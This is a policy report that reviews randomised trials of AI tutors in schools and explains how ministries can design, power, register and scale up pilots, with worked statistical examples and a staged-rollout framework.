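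Eedi began a larger trial in the spring of 2026. According to Eedi's *Launched*, it covers 1,525 pupils in ten UK schools for 12 weeks and uses STAR Maths, an independent standardised test. The four groups get written and video help, human tutors, supervised AI, or supervised AI with information about the pupil's past work. Eedi promised results for summer 2026 but does not appear to have published any by early December.

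Human tutors check every AI message in this trial too, so its results won't show what happens when pupils use the AI alone. The trial may also be too small to detect modest effects. Its registration, Eedi Labs' *Testing the efficacy of AI tutoring in secondary mathematics* (2026), gives a 59% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.1 SD between the two AI groups with the planned 1,200 pupils. The chance should be somewhat higher with 1,525.

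### The trials compared

| Trial | Pupils | Length and use | Test | Result | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khanmigo, Tennessee | Struggling pupils in 18 middle schools | Two school years; 6 to 11 hours of practice a year | Standardised maths test | +0.062 SD a year | Outside researchers, with data from Khan Academy |
| Gemini Guided Learning, Sierra Leone | 1,763 pupils in 12 schools | Eight weeks; about 15 hours | Maths test written by an outside firm | +0.258 SD | Google and Fab AI |
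| GPT-4, Turkey | About 1,000 high school pupils | Four 90-minute sessions | Maths exam without AI | 17% lower with free access; harm largely gone with hints | University researchers |
| Supervised LearnLM, UK | 165 pupils in five schools | Seven weeks; a chat after a wrong answer | First question of the next topic | 66.2% correct, against 60.7% with human tutors | Google and Eedi |
| NUMI, Tennessee | More than 6,000 middle school pupils | One 50-minute session | Maths test a week later | No overall gain from the AI tutor | University researchers |
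| GPT-4o with adapted exercises, Taiwan | 770 high school pupils | Five months | Written programming exam without AI | +0.15 SD over the same tutor with fixed exercises | University researchers |

The results in the table can't be ranked, because the comparison groups differ and so does the breadth of the tests. Pupils using Khanmigo were compared with pupils receiving ordinary remedial teaching, which often included other software, while the Taiwanese pupils were compared with others who had the same AI tutor.

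Developers took part in the two trials in the table with the best results for AI, but these were also the trials in which adults did most to structure or supervise its use. The evidence isn't enough to tell whether the developers' involvement or the adults' role explains the results, and an independent team would have to repeat the Sierra Leone lessons to find out. Google says the Sierra Leone trial is one of a series in several countries and that it will publish reports during the series, so it will be worth checking whether disappointing results appear as promptly as good ones.

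Press releases often convert effects into months of learning, which makes trials harder to compare. *Teaching with Gemini* equates 0.258 SD with 1.2 to 1.7 years of progress, based on typical progress in low- and middle-income countries, where pupils learn slowly. US fifth-graders gain 0.40 SD in a year, so at their pace the same effect would equal about two-thirds of a school year. Chung and colleagues suggest that 0.15 SD could equal as much as six to nine months of schooling, while an American research organisation equated 0.11 SD with about three months. Buyers should ask for the effect size in SD and ignore the conversion to months.

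### How much evidence there is

Stanford's two reviews show that research on AI in education is growing quickly but that little of it comes from schools. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, March 2026) searched more than 800 papers and found 20 that gave strong evidence of cause and effect. None of the 20 tested an AI tool made for pupils in US schools, though a few tested tools for teachers or tutors there. By the November update, the collection had grown to 1,686 papers. Of these, 52 gave strong evidence, and 42 of the 52 studied tools for students.

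Five of the new papers on students cover US schools. Only two, the 50-minute NUMI experiment and a test of an interactive neuroscience text with 58 high school pupils, assigned pupils at random. Two others compared sixth-graders who used Coursemojo, an AI reading and writing tool, with similar pupils who didn't. Coursemojo users scored higher on state reading tests in both, though in one they did no better on a separate standardised test. The fifth is the ALEKS study.

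The reviews are incomplete because they draw mainly on one preprint archive. The list of 52 omits the Khanmigo trial, for example. But adding a few papers wouldn't change the overall picture. Chung and colleagues found that 31 of the 44 studies of learning in an earlier pooled analysis lasted eight weeks or less. The typical group had only about 36 students.

Most of the recent growth is in universities, where results also conflict. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) found a gain of 0.32 SD (range 0.06 to 0.59), mostly on supervised pen-and-paper exams, in classes whose instructors had designed the AI tools. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that an AI assistant reduced students' engagement and grades at the University of Maryland, where the researcher Jing Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 professors to add it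 to their courses. The provost had asked for a trial before giving the assistant to all 40,000 students.

The evidence from Sierra Leone shows that AI tutors can help, and the evidence from Turkey shows that they can also do harm. This isn't enough to predict the effect of a particular product in a particular school system, and Walker and colleagues warn against generalising even across US schools.

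### What nobody has measured

No trial has measured the effects of using an AI tutor for several years. The Tennessee trial comes closest, because some pupils had Khanmigo in both years. In the second year, these pupils gained 0.09 SD, while pupils new to Khanmigo gained 0.22 SD. That might mean the benefit wears off, but pupils who need remedial maths two years running are an unusual group, and the researchers treat the result as exploratory.

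There is also almost no evidence on whether gains fade. In the US studies that found lasting gains, researchers retested students between three days and a week later. The longest gap in Stanford's list is 45 days, in a study of Brazilian undergraduates, where students who had prepared with ChatGPT did worse than those who had used ordinary sources. The Tennessee researchers tried to measure whether the first year's gain lasted through the summer, but it was too small to trace. Reading Recovery's gain on its own test had halved within about five months, and none of these follow-ups would have detected a similar decline.

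Results are mixed on whether weaker pupils gain more or less than others, which matters for England because its programme is for disadvantaged pupils. Most of the best school trials are in maths, so a ministry that wants tutors for history or science has little evidence. The Tennessee researchers are still waiting for state test results for both years. These results are an important check because Khan Academy chose each pupil's exercises using scores on the same test that the researchers used to measure gains.

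Some longer trials are on the way. *Bridging the Gap*, from the research network J-PAL, describes a study of Eedi's tutor with about 5,900 pupils in 236 UK classes over the 2026–27 school year. The Education Endowment Foundation plans three English trials for spring and summer 2027. One will test Gemini's Guided Learning for maths homework over six weeks, and the other two will measure what pupils have learned in science one to three weeks after they use AI. Even if results from all four appear quickly, England will have begun offering AI tutors nationally before anyone knows the effect of a second or third year of use.

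### Older models

Every trial described here used models older than the best ones companies now sell. The Turkish trial used GPT-4 and the Taiwanese one GPT-4o. In Sierra Leone, Google replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3.0 Pro three weeks before the trial ended. By the time Google published the UK trial, it had added LearnLM's teaching abilities to its general Gemini models. School trials take a year or two, so their results will continue to be about older models.

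Newer models could change some results. They make fewer mistakes, can look at a pupil's written work and can hold a spoken conversation, which may help pupils who struggle to type a question. In Arizona, 6,000 middle school pupils had access to Goblins, a maths tutor that lets them talk to a cartoon version of their teacher. Barshay reports that half used it for at least two problems a week, and that Liu thinks the voice feature made pupils want to use it. Regular users scored 0.11 SD higher than similar pupils, though they may have been more motivated. Only 6% used it for half an hour a week.

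Better models would probably do little to fix the problems that the trials found. LearnLM's drafts already contained almost no factual errors in 2025, so accuracy wasn't what held it back. Pupils with Khanmigo mostly didn't ask it for help, so better answers would not have helped most of them. More capable models could make the problem found in the Turkish trial worse. In the ALEKS study, graph problems offered some protection because students found them hard to paste into a chatbot, but a model that can read photographs removes that protection.

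A vendor may therefore be right that its new tutor is better than Khanmigo was in 2025, and the Tennessee result isn't a reason for a ministry to reject it. But the vendor then can't cite the gain in Sierra Leone as evidence for its tutor, because that gain came from models just as old, used in lessons that teachers had carefully planned around them.

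## Designing a pilot that can answer the question

If a vendor's evidence comes from an older model or from lessons that teachers planned in detail, a school system has to find out how the tutor affects its own pupils. A pilot can do that, but the ministry or district must make several decisions before pupils start using the tutor, and most of them are hard to change afterwards.

### The claim and the comparison

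The claim that "AI tutoring works" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the pupils, the amount of use, what the tutor replaces, the test, and the smallest gain that would justify buying the tutor. For example, a pilot could test whether offering the tutor to every Year 9 pupil for two 15-minute maths sessions a week, in place of worksheets, raises scores on an unassisted maths test by at least 0.06 SD after one school year, which is about the gain Khanmigo achieved. The smallest worthwhile gain also determines how large the trial must be, and so its budget. A school system that would buy the tutor for a gain of 0.06 SD needs a trial about six times as large as one that would require at least 0.15 SD.

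If the question is whether to buy the whole package, the fair comparison is what pupils would otherwise be doing. In Tennessee, that was a mixture of small-group teaching, worksheets and other software, so Oreopoulos and Low estimated the effect of replacing that mixture with Khan Academy with Khanmigo. A district whose pupils only do worksheets might gain more. Pilot staff should record what the comparison classes do so that other districts can judge whether the result applies to them.

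To find out whether the AI is worth its extra cost and risk, a pilot has to compare it with the same software with the AI switched off. Eedi's 2026 trial does this by giving one group only written and video help on the same platform. But Eedi Labs chose its group sizes mainly to compare its two AI versions, so it planned for 375 pupils in each AI group and 225 in the group without a tutor, a split that wouldn't suit a buyer. With those numbers, the trial would probably detect an advantage of AI over fixed help only if it was around 0.15 SD or more.

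The AI's own effect is probably smaller than the whole package's, so detecting it takes more pupils. But software can turn the AI on or off for each pupil, as in the NUMI experiment. A pilot can therefore randomly assign the package to some schools or grades and, within those, the tutor to some pupils.

### How many schools

A pilot of the package itself has to be a cluster-randomised trial, which needs a larger sample than a trial that randomises individual pupils, because pupils in the same school resemble each other. The STEPP Center at Northwestern University teaches a simple measure of this increase, called the design effect: 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of pupils tested in each school and ρ is the share of all variation in scores that lies between schools. With 100 pupils per school and ρ = 0.20, the design effect is 20.8, so 100 pupils from one school provide about as much information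 as five pupils picked individually from across the country.

The smallest detectable effect of a trial that assigns whole schools is roughly:

2.8 × √[(4ρ(1 − Rs²) + 4(1 − ρ)(1 − Rp²)/m) / J]

J is the number of schools, half of them with the tutor. Rs² is the share of the differences between schools that pupils' earlier test scores explain, and Rp² is the same share for differences between pupils within a school. The standard error measures how much an estimate typically differs from the truth by chance. An estimate must lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to pass the usual 5% test, and a true effect must lie 0.84 standard errors further from zero to have an 80% chance of passing, which gives the multiplier of 2.8. The multiplier should be a little larger in trials with few schools. Dong and Maynard (2013) cover the formulas for other designs.

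Suppose ρ = 0.20, Rs² = 0.75, Rp² = 0.5 and m = 100. The first term is 4 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.20, and the second is 4 × 0.80 × 0.5 / 100 = 0.016, for a total of 0.216. With 40 schools, the smallest detectable effect is 2.8 × √(0.216 / 40), or about 0.21 SD. Detecting 0.10 SD takes about 170 schools, and 0.06 SD takes about 470.

Nearly all of the 0.216 comes from differences between schools. Testing 200 pupils instead of 100 in each of the 40 schools would lower the smallest detectable effect only from 0.206 to 0.202. Earlier test scores help much more. Without them, a pilot in the same 40 schools could detect only effects of 0.40 SD or larger, so a ministry should secure access to past results before it recruits anyone.

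Randomly assigning grades within schools also helps. If every school has one grade with the tutor and one without, the effects of whatever the two grades share, such as the head teacher and the neighbourhood, cancel out. The numerator over J in the formula becomes 2g + 2(1 − ρ)(1 − Rp²)/n, where n is the number of pupils in each grade and g is the variation specific to a grade that earlier scores don't explain. In the example above, the unexplained variation between whole schools was 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. If a quarter of that is specific to a grade (g = 0.0125), a trial with 50 pupils per grade needs 32 schools to detect an effect of 0.10 SD. If grades within a school differ as much as whole schools do (g = 0.05), it needs about 90.

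| What the lottery assigns | To detect 0.10 SD | To detect 0.06 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Whole schools | 170 schools | 470 schools |
| One of two grades per school, if grades differ a lot | About 90 schools | About 250 schools |
| One of two grades per school, if grades are similar | About 32 schools | About 90 schools |
| Single pupils | About 1,570 pupils | About 4,360 pupils |

A school system should check g in its own records before it relies on the smaller numbers. Mulolli and colleagues found that, with few exceptions, test scores in Michigan, North Carolina, Kentucky and Maryland varied more between teachers within a school than between schools. Where one teacher takes a whole grade, differences between teachers become differences between grades. Adjusting for earlier scores would remove some of this variation, since schools often group pupils by attainment.

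The Tennessee trial, a grade lottery in 18 schools, could detect effects as small as about 0.10 SD, since its estimate for both years combined had a standard error of 0.035. On the assumptions above, a lottery among 18 whole schools could have detected only effects of about 0.31 SD or larger.

The drawback is spillover, in which the tutor also affects pupils in the comparison grades. A teacher who takes both grades may borrow the tutor's hints, or pupils may share log-ins. If the comparison pupils get a quarter of the benefit, a true gain of 0.10 SD appears as 0.075. In most of the Tennessee schools, no teacher led remedial maths for both the tutor and comparison grades. Oreopoulos and Low also checked whether comparison pupils did better in schools where more grades had Khanmigo. They found no sign of spillover, though a trial of this size can't rule it out. In one school, staff moved pupils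 between grades in breach of the lottery, and the researchers had to drop it from the trial. A ministry can reduce both risks by choosing grades with different teachers and tying each account to a named pupil.

Researchers disagree about whether trials with hundreds of schools are realistic. Sam Sims, an education researcher at University College London, has argued that much larger trials are feasible and affordable. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis (2020) doubted this in *On the practicality of extremely large educational RCTs*. Sims, Anders and colleagues report in *Experimental education research* that the trials funded by England's Education Endowment Foundation had become no more precise by 2025. Those trials cost around £500,000 each. At Khanmigo's price, a year of licences for England's 450,000 disadvantaged pupils would cost roughly ten times as much as one trial, so a larger trial is easier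 to justify for a national AI tutor than for most school programmes.

A system can also accept less certainty. IDinsight, a research organisation that works with governments, argues that the usual thresholds suit a sceptical academic audience and that a study made for one decision can use others. If a minister accepts a one in ten chance that a useless tutor will pass the test, the multiplier falls from 2.8 to about 2.1, and the number of schools needed falls from 170 to fewer than 100. That risk is reasonable if the next step is small and easy to undo. A district with only a dozen schools still can't measure a gain of ordinary size on its own. It should join a trial with other districts, or use its own pilot only to find out whether pupils use the tutor.

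### What to measure

The main outcome should be a broad test of the subject that pupils take unassisted and an independent body writes and marks. A ministry wants to know about exam results, so it should judge the tutor by this test, though it can add a narrow one. Sims and colleagues think researchers should use narrow tests more often because the larger effects on them are easier to detect, which is good advice for an experiment on how pupils learn from hints. The software also shouldn't use scores from the main test to choose exercises, as it did in Tennessee.

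A small study can reveal some failures before a full trial. Sims and colleagues describe Helping Handwriting Shine, an English programme meant to make children's handwriting faster so that they could concentrate on what they were writing. Two trials found no clear improvement in writing, and the programme hadn't increased handwriting speed either. A small experiment on speed alone would have revealed the problem for much less money. For an AI tutor, the equivalent first step is to check whether pupils use it. If pupils in three schools don't write to the tutor when they get stuck, there is no reason to pay for a trial in 170 schools.

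The use figures therefore need to cover more than log-ins. A good measure is the one from Tennessee, which took the exercise sessions where a pupil made a mistake and calculated the share in which the pupil wrote to the tutor. The contract should give the evaluators dated message records, because a vendor may count any click as a conversation in its summary. It would also help to ask pupils in both groups which other chatbots they use for schoolwork, since a comparison group today will include pupils who use AI.

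A delayed test is necessary because early gains can reverse, as Reading Recovery's probably did. Pupils should take it after several months without the tutor, and the comparison pupils must not get the tutor before then. The easiest arrangement is a test in June and another in September, before anyone starts again. A test in December would be more informative but would take an extra term. In a trial large enough to detect 0.10 SD, the delayed test would almost certainly detect a loss as large as the one in the Reading Recovery study, but it would probably miss a gain that had shrunk to 0.05, because detecting half the effect takes four times as many schools.

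A trial can measure the difference in the tutor's effect on stronger and weaker pupils more precisely than the overall gain, because both groups sit in the same schools and differences between schools largely cancel. With 40 schools and the values above, it can detect a difference of about 0.11 SD between the two effects, while the smallest overall gain it can detect is 0.21 SD. This assumes that the difference between the effects is similar from school to school. The trial would clearly detect a gap as wide as the one in Sierra Leone, where strong pupils gained far more than weak ones.

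Wellbeing is harder to measure than test scores. Eedi Labs sensibly plans to ask pupils about their confidence, their motivation and how they feel about learning from mistakes. *Design Parameters for Socio-Emotional Learning Outcomes* provides planning values for such measures, which a ministry needs because the values for test scores don't carry over to questionnaires. Questionnaires may also miss people's biggest worry, that pupils give up sooner when the tutor isn't there. Giving pupils one hard problem without the tutor and recording how long each keeps trying would measure that more directly.

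### How long to run it, and what to register

A short pilot usually makes an effect harder to detect. At Tennessee's rate of 0.0072 SD per hour of practice, one 12-week term at half an hour a week would produce a gain of about 0.04 SD, and a trial would need around 900 schools to detect it. A full year of 18 hours would produce about 0.13 SD, which a trial of 100 schools could detect. But pupils rarely reach the planned hours. At the 10.8 hours that pupils in Tennessee managed in the second year, a trial would need about 280 schools. These estimates assume that gains grow in proportion to practice time, which is only roughly true.

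One year may not be enough either. A district that judged Khanmigo after its first year might well have cancelled it and missed the better second year. The improvement could be chance, but it is still a reason to check how many hours students used a tutor before blaming the tutor for a weak first year. Use figures are available within weeks, so a district doesn't have to wait a year to cancel a tool that nobody opens.

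Registering a trial means publishing its plan before the results exist. Eedi Labs submitted its plan to a public registry four days before its tutoring began. The entry should name the main test and its date, the number of schools, the groups of pupils that researchers will compare, and which pupils count in the analysis. Otherwise a team that measures ten things can lead its report with whichever one turned out well. Researchers can still change a registered plan, but readers can see what changed. Oreopoulos and Low announced they would drop one badly staffed school in the second year only, then left it out of both years because the same problems had applied throughout. Readers can judge that decision because the original plan is public.

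The rule for which pupils to count can bias a pilot's results. In Tennessee, pupils left the remedial sessions once their scores were high enough. If the tutor works, its most successful pupils will leave the group, and comparing only those who remain will make the tutor look less effective. The researchers therefore kept every pupil in the analysis once they had joined. When they counted only the pupils still in sessions, the Khanmigo group's starting scores were 0.088 SD below the comparison group's, compared with 0.044 SD below for the full sample.

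### Why pilot gains shrink

A good pilot result nearly always overstates the effect a programme will have across the whole school system. In Kraft and colleagues' review of human tutoring, the average effect was 0.55 SD for programmes with fewer than 100 pupils, 0.32 for those with 100 to 399, 0.25 for those with 400 to 999, and 0.14 for those with 1,000 or more. Only nine of the 265 trials were in the largest group.

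Actual expansions, which researchers studied without lotteries, did even worse. Nashville's schools managed to staff a programme that reached more than 4,000 pupils, but it raised reading scores by 0.09 SD and left maths scores unchanged. England's National Tutoring Programme raised primary pupils' scores by 0.06 SD in maths and 0.03 SD in English, and did not raise scores among pupils aged 14 to 16. Kraft, who had called for large-scale tutoring, told The Hechinger Report that researchers needed to "recalibrate" their expectations.

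Part of the decline is real. Larger programmes had more pupils per tutor and less tutoring time, the pupils who join later may need the help less, and the quality of delivery often drops. An AI tutor avoids some of these problems because every pupil gets the same software, but the adults who support it, such as the field monitors in Sierra Leone, are harder to scale up. An AI tutor may well lose less of its effect than human tutoring does, but nobody has tested this.

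The rest is a statistical effect that would appear even if schools delivered the programme perfectly. If the tutor's true effect is 0.06 SD and a ministry tests it in 40 schools, the standard error is about 0.073. An estimate would have to exceed 0.14 SD to be significant at the 5% level, so every significant result would be more than double the true effect. About one pilot in eight would reach that threshold, and the average estimate among those pilots would be 0.18 SD. *Quantifying “Promising Trials Bias” in Randomized Controlled Trials in Education (2022)* estimated this exaggeration in 22 English trials that funders had considered promising. The results overstated the true effects by 52% on the most generous assumptions, and by a factor of more than five on the assumptions the researchers thought most reasonable.

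To correct for it, a ministry needs to know what programmes like this one usually achieve. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) reviewed 141 large British and American trials with 1.2 million pupils, commissioned by two funders that publish every result. The average effect was 0.06 SD, or 0.04 SD when more precise trials were given more weight. The typical trial could detect only effects of 0.17 SD or more, and 40% of the trials couldn't distinguish an effective programme from an ineffective one.

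Deke, Finucane and Thal (2022), in *The BASIE (BAyeSian Interpretation of Estimates) Framework for Interpreting Findings*, an official US guide, explain how to combine such earlier evidence with a new result. According to the summary by CREATE Adult Skills, researchers should report both the ordinary estimate and a "shrunken" one. In its simplest form the calculation is:

discounted effect = prior + w × (pilot result − prior), where w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

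The prior is the average effect of similar programmes, τ (tau) is how widely their true effects spread around that average, and SE is the pilot's standard error. When a pilot is precise, w is close to 1 and the adjusted estimate stays close to the pilot's result.

Suppose a 40-school pilot finds a gain of 0.20 SD. With a prior of 0.05 and a spread of 0.07, an assumption that fits the large trials reasonably well, the weight on the pilot result (w) is about 0.48 and the discounted effect is 0.12 SD. The same gain in 170 schools would shrink only to 0.17. If a vendor objects that AI tutors are better than the average school programme, the ministry can try a prior of 0.10, in the middle of the usual range for maths software, which raises the 40-school estimate to 0.15.

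The 0.12 SD estimate still describes the schools in the pilot, and the tutoring review suggests reducing it further for the whole system. In the trials closest to what a US district would run, the effect in programmes with 1,000 pupils or more was about three-quarters of the effect in those with 400 to 999. In the full sample it was just over half. Multiplying 0.12 SD by those ratios gives 0.07 to 0.09 SD. This range may be slightly too low, because some of the decline in the tutoring trials is the same statistical effect that the first step removes. But 0.07 SD for $15 a pupil would still be a good purchase, so discounting a pilot's result isn't always a reason to delay.

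### When the tutor changes during the trial

Unlike a textbook, an AI tutor may change during a trial. In the Tennessee trial, the largest estimated gain, 0.074 SD, came in the term after Khanmigo's chat window began to open automatically, compared with 0.021 the term before. Someone with only the test scores might have credited the new window. It took dated message records to show that pupils wrote no more often than before. The differences between the term estimates are also no larger than chance would produce.

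The strictest solution is for the company to freeze the product, keeping the same model, instructions and screens for pilot schools until the final test. The result then applies to a specific version. But that version may no longer be on sale when the result arrives, and pilot pupils go without improvements in the meantime, including safety fixes. Companies also retire old models. It is easier to get a contract that freezes the product for one term at a time, with updates in the holidays and an exception for urgent fixes.

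Every pilot should log changes to the tutor, which takes little work. The company records the date of each change, what it altered (the model, its instructions, the screen or the choice of exercises) and which pupils received it. But a log can't be used to measure the effect of a change, because the time of year and the topics taught in class change too.

A short test after each update can compare how much pupils learn from the new and old versions. The company randomly moves half the pupils to the new version, keeps the rest on the old one for two weeks, and then gives everyone a brief unassisted quiz. About 1,570 pupils are enough to detect a difference of 0.10 SD, so a platform with several thousand users can run the test without recruiting new schools. The quiz measures only what pupils learned that fortnight, so it can't confirm that a year-long gain has survived the update, but it should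 catch a version that has started to hand out answers, as the unrestricted chatbot did in Turkey. Teachers could catch the same fault earlier by running a fixed set of typical pupil messages through both versions and comparing the replies.

The three methods work best together: a freeze within each term, a log throughout, and a short test whenever the model changes. Some updates are too large for these methods because they create a different product, such as when a tutor that students had to open themselves begins to speak and start conversations. If an update like that arrives halfway through the pilot, the ministry should report the first half separately and begin a new comparison.

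### Pilots that cannot inform a decision

A pilot whose main evidence is a satisfaction survey can't support a decision, however good its results look, because pupils can like a tutor that teaches them less than taking notes would. Eedi Labs, which sells a tutor itself, notes that most published evaluations of AI tutors rely on such surveys or on short laboratory tasks.

A pilot in volunteer schools is less of a problem. If the ministry draws lots among the volunteers, the result is sound for schools like them, but it may not hold for schools that didn't want the tutor. Sims and colleagues could identify only a few education experiments with roughly representative samples, all of them on American government programmes. Ganimian makes a similar complaint in *Not Drawn to Scale?* about early trials in developing countries, which often relied on well-run charities and small groups of conveniently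 chosen schools. Unlike most researchers, a ministry can pick schools from a complete list and require them to take part. If it can't require participation, it should at least recruit some schools with weak connections and sceptical teachers.

The most misleading design compares heavy users with light users, so it can't separate the tutor's effect from pupils' motivation. Vendors like it because it needs no comparison group, and it can make the AI in particular look more effective than it is. Among Tennessee pupils with Khanmigo, each extra chat per week was associated with a score 0.006 standard deviations higher, but this did not hold once the researchers controlled for skills mastered. A vendor could have accurately reported the first result without mentioning the adjustment.

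Comparisons without a lottery aren't always this poor. Sims and colleagues argue that when many schools already use a program, researchers can match them with similar schools on several years of past results, often faster and more precisely than in a trial. Checks against real lotteries found typical errors of 0.03 SD in one set of English programs and 0.01 SD in another. An error of 0.03 SD is tolerable when testing whether a tutor adds 0.15 SD, but it is half the size of a 0.06 SD gain. The method also depends on comparing whole schools. Sims and colleagues warn that differences between individual pupils who do and don't take up a program are considerably harder to remove.

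## Expanding in stages, and what waiting costs

A ministry with a good pilot result still has to decide how fast to offer the tutor to other schools. Some schools will get it before others in any case, because staff can train only so many teachers and set up so many accounts at a time. In a staged rollout, the ministry uses that delay to learn, and expands to more schools only if the results from the previous stage are good enough.

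### Drawing lots for the order of joining

In a randomised phase-in, every school is due to get the tutor if it works, and a lottery decides when. Suppose a ministry wants to offer an AI tutor to 100,000 pupils in 1,000 schools. It first lists all the schools and checks their devices and internet connections, because a school that can't run the tutor in its allotted year weakens the comparison. It then groups schools with similar past results, size and location, and draws lots within each group, because otherwise the early schools might be mostly strong or mostly urban. The ministry should hold the draw in public and settle every school's start date at once. If keen head teachers can swap places later, the ministry ends up comparing keen schools with reluctant ones.

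The first schools start using the tutor while the rest carry on as before. At the end of the year, pupils in both groups take the same test without the tutor. Researchers compare schools by the start date they drew, even if some started late or barely used the tutor, which gives the intent-to-treat effect. Then the next block joins and the ministry can repeat the comparison, this time with ordinary schools that get less attention from the project team. Once the last schools have joined, every school has the tutor, so the ministry can only compare schools that have had it for three years with schools that have had it for one. This can still show whether more years of use help, which no trial of AI tutors has measured.

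Summit's founder objected that a lottery would leave half the schools without help they could have had. A phase-in mostly answers this objection, because schools wait only a year or two. A ministry can also give every school the program at once, but only for some year groups. In the trial of Maths-Whizz, a computer-assisted learning program for English primary schools, schools in both halves of the lottery used the program in some year groups and kept others as the comparison (Aston, Sahasranaman and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluation of Whizz Education*).

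Phase-ins have weaknesses. Schools that know the tutor is coming may stop paying for other maths help, which would make the tutor look better than it is. Others may lose patience and buy a rival product, so the ministry has to keep asking the waiting schools what maths help they are using. And if the company changes its model every few months, each block of schools joins a slightly different programme.

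### Four stages and their gates

A gate is a point where the ministry decides whether to continue, hold or stop, using conditions it wrote in advance. The table gives the conditions for continuing in the 1,000-school system. The thresholds are examples, and each ministry would have to choose its own before seeing any results.

| Stage | Use | Learning | Harm | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. One term, 20 schools | Pupils write to the tutor in a third of the sessions where they make a mistake | Too early to test | No serious safety failure that the company can't fix within a week | Teachers' hours per class are known |
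| 2. One year, 100 schools | Pupils average at least half of the planned 18 hours | Discounted gain of 0.04 SD or more | No loss on the delayed test, overall or among the weakest third | Full cost per pupil, including staff time, is below a set limit |
| 3. One year, 500 schools | Same level, without the pilot's extra staff | Gain of 0.04 SD or more in the schools that have just joined | As in stage 2, and pupils don't give up sooner on a hard problem without the tutor | The company has agreed a price for all schools |
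| 4. All 1,000 schools, renewed each year | Same level | New versions do at least as well as old ones in short tests | As in stage 3 | The system can still leave within a term |

One third is about twice the median that Oreopoulos and Low found in Tennessee. Khanmigo would therefore have failed in stage 1, even though the package that included it probably raised scores. The sensible response is to buy the exercises without the tutor.

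Requiring more than half the planned hours can stop a program that works. In one trial, 63 schools were encouraged to use Maths-Whizz for 45 to 60 minutes a week. Pupils averaged 32 minutes, and the Education Endowment Foundation still reported the equivalent of one extra month's progress.

The harm condition should need less proof than the learning condition. Under the previous section's assumptions, testing pupils in 100 schools with the tutor and 100 without gives a standard error of about 0.033 SD. If the ministry stops whenever the delayed test shows a loss larger than one standard error, it will catch a true loss of 0.10 SD about 98% of the time. It will also stop a tutor with no effect about one time in six, which matters little, and will almost never stop one that truly adds 0.08 SD.

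Pupils take the delayed test in September, when the next schools would normally start, so those schools can join in October instead. A ministry should also limit how long a programme can stay at the same size, because a pilot that nobody wants to end can otherwise run indefinitely. For example, a tutor with middling results could stay in 100 schools for one more year, after which the ministry would have to expand it or stop.

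### Who should hold the decision

The people who run the programme shouldn't decide whether it has met the conditions for expanding, since their jobs and reputations depend on the answer. South Korea's ministry chose its launch date in internal meetings and then defended it until two months before the start. An outside evaluator should instead report whether the programme met each condition and publish the figures. The minister or the elected school board should then decide whether to expand, and publicly explain any departure from the written rule. If nobody decides by the deadline, the programme should stay at its current size.

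In an emergency, a head teacher or senior official should be able to switch the tutor off the same day without asking anyone, because a short interruption does little harm. Los Angeles officials used this kind of power in September 2026, when they barred all pupils from generative AI on their own authority. Board members found out at a committee meeting. One of them, Nick Melvoin, did not object to the decision but expressed "some discomfort" that it hadn't come from the board (Blume, 2026, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*). Officials who stop a programme should tell the board immediately and ask it to confirm the decision within a few weeks.

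### Pilot first, or launch to everyone

Expanding in stages takes time, and a worked example shows when that time is well spent. The example covers 100,000 pupils a year for four years. The tutor has a 40% chance of raising scores by 0.08 SD a year, about what Khanmigo achieved in its second year in Tennessee. It has a 40% chance of having no effect and a 20% chance of lowering scores by 0.10 SD a year, perhaps because pupils let it do their thinking. Total effects are measured in pupils × SD, so 1,000 pupils who each gain 0.08 SD count as 80.

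The average yearly effect is 0.4 × 0.08 − 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.012 SD. If the ministry launches to everyone and never checks the results, it can expect a total effect of 100,000 × 4 × 0.012 = 4,800 SD.

If the ministry pilots the tutor with 10% of pupils for a year, that year yields only 10,000 × 0.012 = 120. Expanding only if the effect is positive then adds 0.4 × 0.08 × 100,000 × 3 = 9,600 over the remaining three years. If the ministry instead launches to everyone, measures the effect and can freely stop when the tutor doesn't work, it gets the same 9,600 and a larger first-year yield.

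| Strategy | Year one | Years two to four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to everyone, never check | 1,200 | 3,600 | 4,800 |
| Pilot with 10%, expand only if positive | 120 | 9,600 | 9,720 |
| Launch to everyone, measure, stop freely | 1,200 | 9,600 | 10,800 |

The fast launch's advantage depends on the ministry being able to stop a harmful tutor. If it can't, the tutor continues for three more years, an average loss of 0.2 × 0.10 × 100,000 × 3 = 6,000. If p is the chance that the ministry can't stop it, the fast launch is worth 10,800 − 6,000p. That is less than the pilot's 9,720 when p is above 18%, so the pilot is then the better choice.

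The earlier cases suggest the chance is often higher than that. None of the programmes in Peru, Los Angeles or South Korea stopped because somebody measured pupils' learning and found no gain. These cases are well known because they went wrong, so they are not a fair sample, but they give no reason to assume that stopping is easy.

A ministry that can't stop a bad programme may also ignore a bad pilot. If it would expand anyway with probability q, the pilot also loses 6,000q, and is the better choice only if p is more than 18 percentage points higher than q. A gap that large is plausible, because cancelling a programme that 1,000 schools use is harder than not extending it beyond 100. But a minister who has already announced a national launch date has probably lost most of this advantage.

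The example depends on several assumptions:

- The ministry learns the true effect exactly, and in time for the second year.
- The effect is the same every year, adds up and doesn't fade.
- The pilot schools are typical of the rest.
- A tutor with no effect costs nothing, although licences alone would be about $1.5 million a year at Khanmigo's price.
- A loss of 0.10 SD is exactly as bad as a gain of 0.10 is good.

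The last of these is a value judgement. If a ministry gives losses twice the weight of equal gains, the pilot scores higher, 9,520 to 8,800, even when stopping is free.

Launching to everyone also leaves no comparison group, so the ministry would have to withhold the tutor from some pupils to measure its effect. Withholding it from 10% of pupils in the first year lowers the fast launch's total to 10,680 but leaves the break-even point at about 18%.

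The result is most sensitive to the chance of harm. In this table the chance of a gain stays at 0.4, and the chance of no effect changes to make up the difference.

| Chance of harm | Pilot first | Launch, measure, stop freely | The pilot wins if the chance of being unable to stop is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9,820 | 11,800 | 66% |
| 0.2 | 9,720 | 10,800 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 9,620 | 9,800 | 2% |

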